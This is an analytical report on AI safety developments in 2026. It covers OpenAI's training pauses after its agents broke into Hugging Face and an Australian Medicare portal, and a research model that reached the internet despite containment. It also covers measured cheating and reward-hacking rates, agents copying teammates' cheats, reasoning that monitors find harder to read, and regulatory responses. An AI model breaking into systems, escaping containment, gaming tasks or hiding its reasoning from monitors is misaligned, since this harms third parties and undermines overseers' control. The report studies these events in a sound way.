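On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's rules. *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on September 1. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

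According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

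OpenAI began isolating its test environments more strictly. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also extended its monitoring to all training and testing with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. In Christiano's terms, that overhead alone would make the monitored work about 83% efficient, and he thinks society could probably handle that gap.

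A month later a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this only helps once somebody knows about a problem. In July the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them.

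In the September episode, a model got online again soon after the company tightened its controls, which counts against the idea that developers can quickly repair a known fault. This failure was much smaller than the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Pachocki on generalization

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), that calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. Generalization is how a model behaves in situations that its training did not cover. A model trained on thousands of examples not to read private email might or might not also leave private medical records alone.

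He separates goal alignment (whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given) from value alignment (whether it holds to good principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are strange). His long-term worry is about values, which have to hold even when the AI believes nobody is supervising it.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train for this, and a weakness in each. Developers can reward good behavior, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers, which also went against their training. Developers can also build on decent patterns that a model picked up from its original training data. But if they then train it hard on very difficult goals, it may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever achieves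 them.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, and Pachocki doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, developers can't calculate in advance what values a model will have, so they have to test each one. He therefore thinks the ability to check whether alignment has worked is arguably even more important at present than the alignment methods themselves.

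OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives models no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls the situation with Astra alarming.

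Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this becomes harder to confirm as monitoring gets worse. Suppose an older and a newer model each misbehave in 40 of every 10,000 tasks. If monitors catch 90% of cases in the older model and 45% in the newer one, they will detect 36 cases in the older model and 18 in the newer one. The newer model would seem to misbehave half as often, even though its behavior had not improved. OpenAI also monitors what its models do, so it does not rely only on their written reasoning.

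He hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, and he thinks the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. But although he is chief scientist of a company whose method is iterative deployment, he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Whether newer models cheat less

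Cheating is one of the few kinds of misbehavior that outsiders have measured in many models. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it, and that overall cheating rates did not rise or fall with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives some of the rates, each from 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance.

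In its own tests, however, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, according to the news site Forkast. So different testers got different results on whether the model had improved on its predecessors.

The security company Gray Swan published a larger comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one of them, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, including these:

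| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

How often a model cheats seems to depend more on its developer than on its age. Google's newer models cheat much less than its older one, but Anthropic's two models cheat at the same rate even though Fable 5.2 is newer. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Gray Swan's reports on them are dated a day apart. AISI likewise concluded that training methods strongly affect cheating.

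OpenAI's low rates are the best evidence here that a company can learn from its failures. After the breach, it expanded training that rewards a model for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, and its later models ranked first in an outside test. Nobody can tell how much that training helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol was given different tests.

A cheating rate of 0.8% would still produce about 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. AISI adds that the harm could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because stronger models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

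Models may also try to work out what a test is for. Forkast reports that in one assessment by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. A more capable model that guessed correctly could score better without behaving better in ordinary use.

### How behavior spreads to new settings

Testing agents one at a time can also miss how they behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

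The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The agents picked this up from what they read, without any new training, so a developer could fix a model's training and still see the cheating return once a single cheat entered the agents' shared records.

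Training can spread bad behavior too. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If small cheats lead to worse failures, developers who remove the cheats early may also prevent failures that no one has thought to test for.

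Good behavior may not have to carry over to every situation. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Such an AI might help people for very odd reasons and still be safe, provided it turns down every real chance to seize power. This requires less of designers than giving it human values in full, but a real chance to seize power is also the one situation in which they can't safely let it fail.

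### A system that could prevent correction

Someone who trusts iteration can point out that people found all of these failures in time to correct them. OpenAI locked away the model behind the breach, its later models cheat less, and the agents' behavior in May was an early sign of what happened in July. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can answer that stronger models kept doing things that people had not predicted from tests on earlier models, and that OpenAI learned of the worst case only after its agents had broken into another company.

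Both are right about the events. Some people had foreseen the general kinds of failure (cheating, escaping and gathering access), but developers were much worse at predicting when and how a model would fail and how much damage it would do. The year's record therefore supports Christiano's view that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, and also his pessimism about whether companies will act on what they learn.

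We can learn much less from these incidents about an AI that could stop people from correcting it. The agents were mostly trying to get test answers, and they left written accounts of what they were doing that investigators could later read. An AI planning a treacherous turn might show no misbehavior while it was weak.

How much a developer learns when its weaker models pass their tests depends on how likely the tests were to catch a model with hidden aims. Suppose there is initially a 50% probability that the developer's models have hidden aims, and five generations then pass without any sign of them. If a model with hidden aims had a 50% chance of being caught in each generation, that probability falls to about 3%. If the chance of being caught was only 5%, it falls to about 44%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. No one knows the real chance of being caught, and it probably falls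 as models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

Developers could also try to avoid building such a system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If an AI stayed weak enough for people to overrule it, they could still correct its mistakes, and lessons from earlier systems would be more likely to apply. But a company that accepted such a limit would still be at risk from any rival that didn't.

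## Whether outside institutions can act in time

Only an institution outside the companies, such as a regulator, a court or a group of governments, could make every developer accept such a limit, and these institutions need time to act. There is now some evidence about how much time they need, because in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems, including a government's.

### What a delay costs

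An institution has to notice a problem, decide what to do about it and enforce the decision, and AI keeps improving during all three stages. METR estimates that the length of software task AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months. If a response takes d months, task length grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(d/3.6)

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth at the older rate, every 7 months |
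|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.06 times | 1.03 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |

The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. At the newer rate, their successors would reach 48 hours three months later and about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, after 18 months. If lawmakers began drafting a bill in response to the 27-hour models, it might not take effect until the 860-hour models arrived.

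The trend may not hold for 18 months, and being able to do longer tasks does not make a model correspondingly more dangerous. But on this arithmetic, nine days spent passing a warning between offices matter much less than the time a parliament needs to write a new law. A regulator that already has legal powers can act without waiting for that law. The type of rule also matters, because a list of required tests may be out of date before it takes effect, whereas a duty to report every break-in makes sense for any model.

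### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

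OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting law could shorten only the second period. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, which would have saved about two weeks. The first period can be shortened only if developers monitor their agents while the agents are working.

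Even the 15-day rule might not have applied. Anthropic's definition of a critical incident covers stolen or maliciously altered models, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach seems to fit none of these. Australia's review recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A definition this wide produces many trivial reports, but even a fairly trivial incident can be a useful warning, as this breach was.

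Deciding how to respond took longer than passing on the message. The government ordered a review in September and accepted its 18 recommendations on November 10. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

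The government plans to introduce its AI safety law in 2027. If the law took effect a year after the breach, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown tenfold by then on METR's trend, and more than thirtyfold by the end of 2027.

Australia may have no law to enforce in this case. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The review suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

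Faster reports would also go to agencies that are themselves slow. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit which found that Services Australia reported 117 of its own 165 data breaches (71%) to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. A law would not by itself supply people who can test models and investigate incidents, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find them.

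### What European law covers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

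In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early December, the Commission was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

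OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so a formal case would open five or six months later, when the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about threefold. Opening a case is much quicker than writing a law, but it is only the first step in the case.

The Commission may then find that the Act doesn't apply. Zhang Ying (2026), in a Chinese-language article for *Internet Law Review*, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's duties to test models and report serious incidents fall on companies that put a model on the market. The model most involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Stanciuc's account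 gives an argument that it does, because the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Companies can also use a model internally without ever selling it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover some of these models, and says the question is especially important for recursive self-improvement, which often relies on internal models. If the research exemption protected an AI that was building its successor, European regulators might be unable to act until the successor, or an even later model, went on sale. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office has at least raised the automation of AI research, in a November briefing to the Act's advisory forum that also covered incidents.

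Some American state laws cover a little more of a model's development. Zhang notes that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model when deciding whether its law applies, and that Illinois explicitly covers development. But the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

### Rules that begin at release

Rick Korzekwa predicted this difficulty three years earlier in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). It describes a common approach in which a company builds a product, somebody tests it, and the company improves it or releases it. This works for cars because a faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on a public road.

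He gives two reasons why it may fail for advanced AI. Tests on a finished system may not reveal how it will behave later. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated robot when human judges thought it was grasping an object, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. In another, simulated organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stopped reproducing there, which hid the fast reproduction the researcher was trying to remove.

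The second reason is that AI can do damage while its makers are still developing it. An AI that gets onto the internet during a test might copy itself or break into other systems. A regulator that controls only the release would then act too late. In 2023 this was mostly a forecast, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without having been released.

Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules may be useful alongside other measures, especially early on. For example, they can stop a company from selling a model that helps people make weapons. But the faster AI improves inside a laboratory, the more can happen before anyone applies for permission to release it. Outsiders can act earlier only if they know what the laboratory is doing.

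### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Compared with what Anthropic's June framework had proposed to make compulsory, these arrangements give outsiders a more continuous presence but somewhat less freedom to publish.

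| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | What Anthropic proposed for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor | The most capable models, full risk reports and answers to relevant questions |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Almost unrestricted, apart from confidential information |
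| Power to stop work | None | None | None for evaluators, but a government agency could seek to block deployment |

People inside a company can notice problems much sooner than a regulator who sends it letters. In the Hugging Face case, an assessor who could talk to both OpenAI teams might have connected the warning in May with the related problem in July. By contrast, METR's earlier review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. On METR's own trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown by about 60% in that time.

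Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. If METR found that a training run was unsafe, it could warn Anthropic and then the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to continue. So embedded evaluators shorten the first stage of an institution's response but leave the other two to the company, unless a government is ready to act on what they report.

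They also depend on the company's cooperation. No law required either arrangement, and an evaluator that expected to lose its access might soften its criticism. In its framework, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That would need more good evaluators than now exist, and METR already appears on both companies' lists.

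### How soon a capability spreads

Even if outsiders could stop one company, others would probably reach the same capability soon. How far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones gives a rough estimate of how soon. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

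The Australian government took about three months to learn of the Medicare breach. If a regulator took that long to learn that one company's model had a dangerous ability, and then needed more time to decide what to do, it might restrict the model only after people had downloaded an equivalent one.

Both estimates compare models that are already public, so society may have more time than they suggest. If a company keeps a new model to itself for three months and an open model matches it three months after release, the ability becomes freely available six months after it first appeared. The extra time helps only if defenders know the ability exists. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. The disclosure gave others a chance to fix software before comparable models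 spread.

Half a year is long enough to repair a program or change a password policy, but the larger defenses in Anthropic's framework, such as disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, take years to build. Governments would have to start on those before they knew exactly which capability was coming.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are an early test of these defenses. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with stolen or resold access to closed ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the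 first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the new cases probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many.

The British agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports a similar view from the Australian government, which says AI is cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours, but that its agencies can still protect themselves without the most advanced models. They mainly need to do what they should already have been doing, such as installing security updates promptly and limiting who can reach important systems.

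Organizations have to make decisions faster to follow official advice on AI-enabled cyber attacks. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, official Australian guidance, tells boards to accept that services may go offline briefly while staff install urgent fixes. A hospital that waits for its monthly maintenance window gives attackers weeks to exploit a flaw, when they need only hours. According to Cyber Daily, the Five Eyes intelligence partners recommended similar measures in a June warning and urged organizations to replace old systems before attackers find them.

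This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenses outside the model can provide much of the protection. But even if good practice stops nearly all attacks, say 99%, eight times as many attacks would mean eight times as many get through. The advice also rests on attacks seen so far, most of which used familiar methods. If open models match Astra's ability to exploit unknown flaws in about half a year, installing updates for known flaws will protect people less well.

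### Proposals to slow the frontier

If institutions can't act quickly enough, developers could slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios reports that the signatories doubted any laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

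Some lawmakers who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California also think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify. They still want government action.

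Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made stronger proposals as the year went on. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compares governments to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed useless tasks and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety tests. He thought that by the time the dangers were clear enough to target, early government action was at least a year behind.

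In June he wanted governments to treat advanced AI somewhat like aircraft. Independent testers would examine each of the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government could then block a model's release. Korzekwa's objection applies to much of this plan, because the government could use this power, the strongest in the plan, only after a company had built the model.

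In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes controls earlier in development: evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

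The wait would matter little while progress was slow, but a great deal if AI began to improve itself very fast. In the earlier example, where each generation of AI takes half as long to build as the last, five generations arrive within about three weeks. If each had to wait for its predecessor to pass a 60-day or 90-day review, those five generations would take at least 10 to 15 months. Outsiders would have five chances to examine the results instead of almost none.

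That calculation assumes that work on the next generation stops during a review. In practice, older models could keep helping with it. A company might also avoid the rule by making several small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". Five successive improvements of 20% would make a model about 2.5 times as capable. The rule would need to compare each model with the last one reviewed, and somebody would need a reliable way to measure the difference.

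### Capture, rivals and verification

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that the largest companies will shape rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules it proposes for its own industry. But its June framework would exempt most small companies, because it would apply only to developers that train very large models and either have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Capture might do more harm if the big companies kept the rules but weakened the tests. Publicly funding evaluators and assigning them at random would help prevent that, and neither measure requires anyone to trust Anthropic's motives.

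Rivals who refuse to join are a harder problem. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only about three months behind the leading American models. If American companies stopped work for 90 days while Chinese developers continued, a single wait would erase roughly all of the American lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because Amodei's proposal would not stop all work and followers may progress partly by copying leaders. In its framework, Anthropic asks developers to watch for rivals training on their models' outputs, a method called distillation. If followers depend on distillation, slowing the leader would slow them too. But repeated waits would favor countries outside the agreement, and Axios reports that American companies and officials fear this outcome.

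A government could try to bring China into the agreement, but each side would then have to check that the other was complying. Large data centers are hard to hide and inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to tell whether those chips are answering customers' questions or running experiments to improve the next model. A limit on the computing power used in training would also weaken over time, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing. Anthropic's framework suggests that rules may eventually need to measure capability directly. The employees' letter asked for work on pacing tools, which is sensible because an agreement that nobody can check would mostly restrain those who intend to keep it.

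The legislators' proposal could begin sooner because it needs only the leading laboratories to agree. It would not bind anyone else, though, and competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products. Governments could bind everyone, but they have not yet agreed to do so.

### Slow progress can escape attention

Slower AI progress gives institutions more time to act, but it may give them less reason to do so. A single alarming step attracts scrutiny. For example, before CERN started its largest particle collider, physicists investigated whether it could destroy the Earth and concluded that it posed no danger. The planned start gave them a clear deadline for that check, which a long series of small AI upgrades does not provide.

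If a government reviewed only steps that carried more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, it would examine a single advance with a 10% risk. But if developers made the same progress in a hundred steps, each with a 0.1% risk, no step would trigger a review, and the total risk would still be about 9.5%. People would also have seen AI become more capable dozens of times without disaster, so anyone who kept warning of one would sound alarmist. The government could avoid this problem by reviewing the accumulated change at regular intervals, if it were willing to do so after years in which nothing had gone badly wrong.

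AI might also be harder to restrain by then. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is already tied to expectations about AI. If hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on AI over ten years, switching it off could itself cause a disaster. Officials' plans for the economy of 2026 might also no longer fit, especially if many people had lost their jobs.

Slow progress still seems safer overall. Engineers who work in small steps are more likely to recognize a fault, and outsiders have more time to see which projects are becoming dangerous. Small steps also tend to produce small accidents, which can prompt a government to act after it has ignored abstract warnings. The Medicare breach did little direct harm, yet within five months Australia's government was planning a regulator and new criminal offenses. The government learned of the breach only because OpenAI reviewed its records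 and reported what it found.
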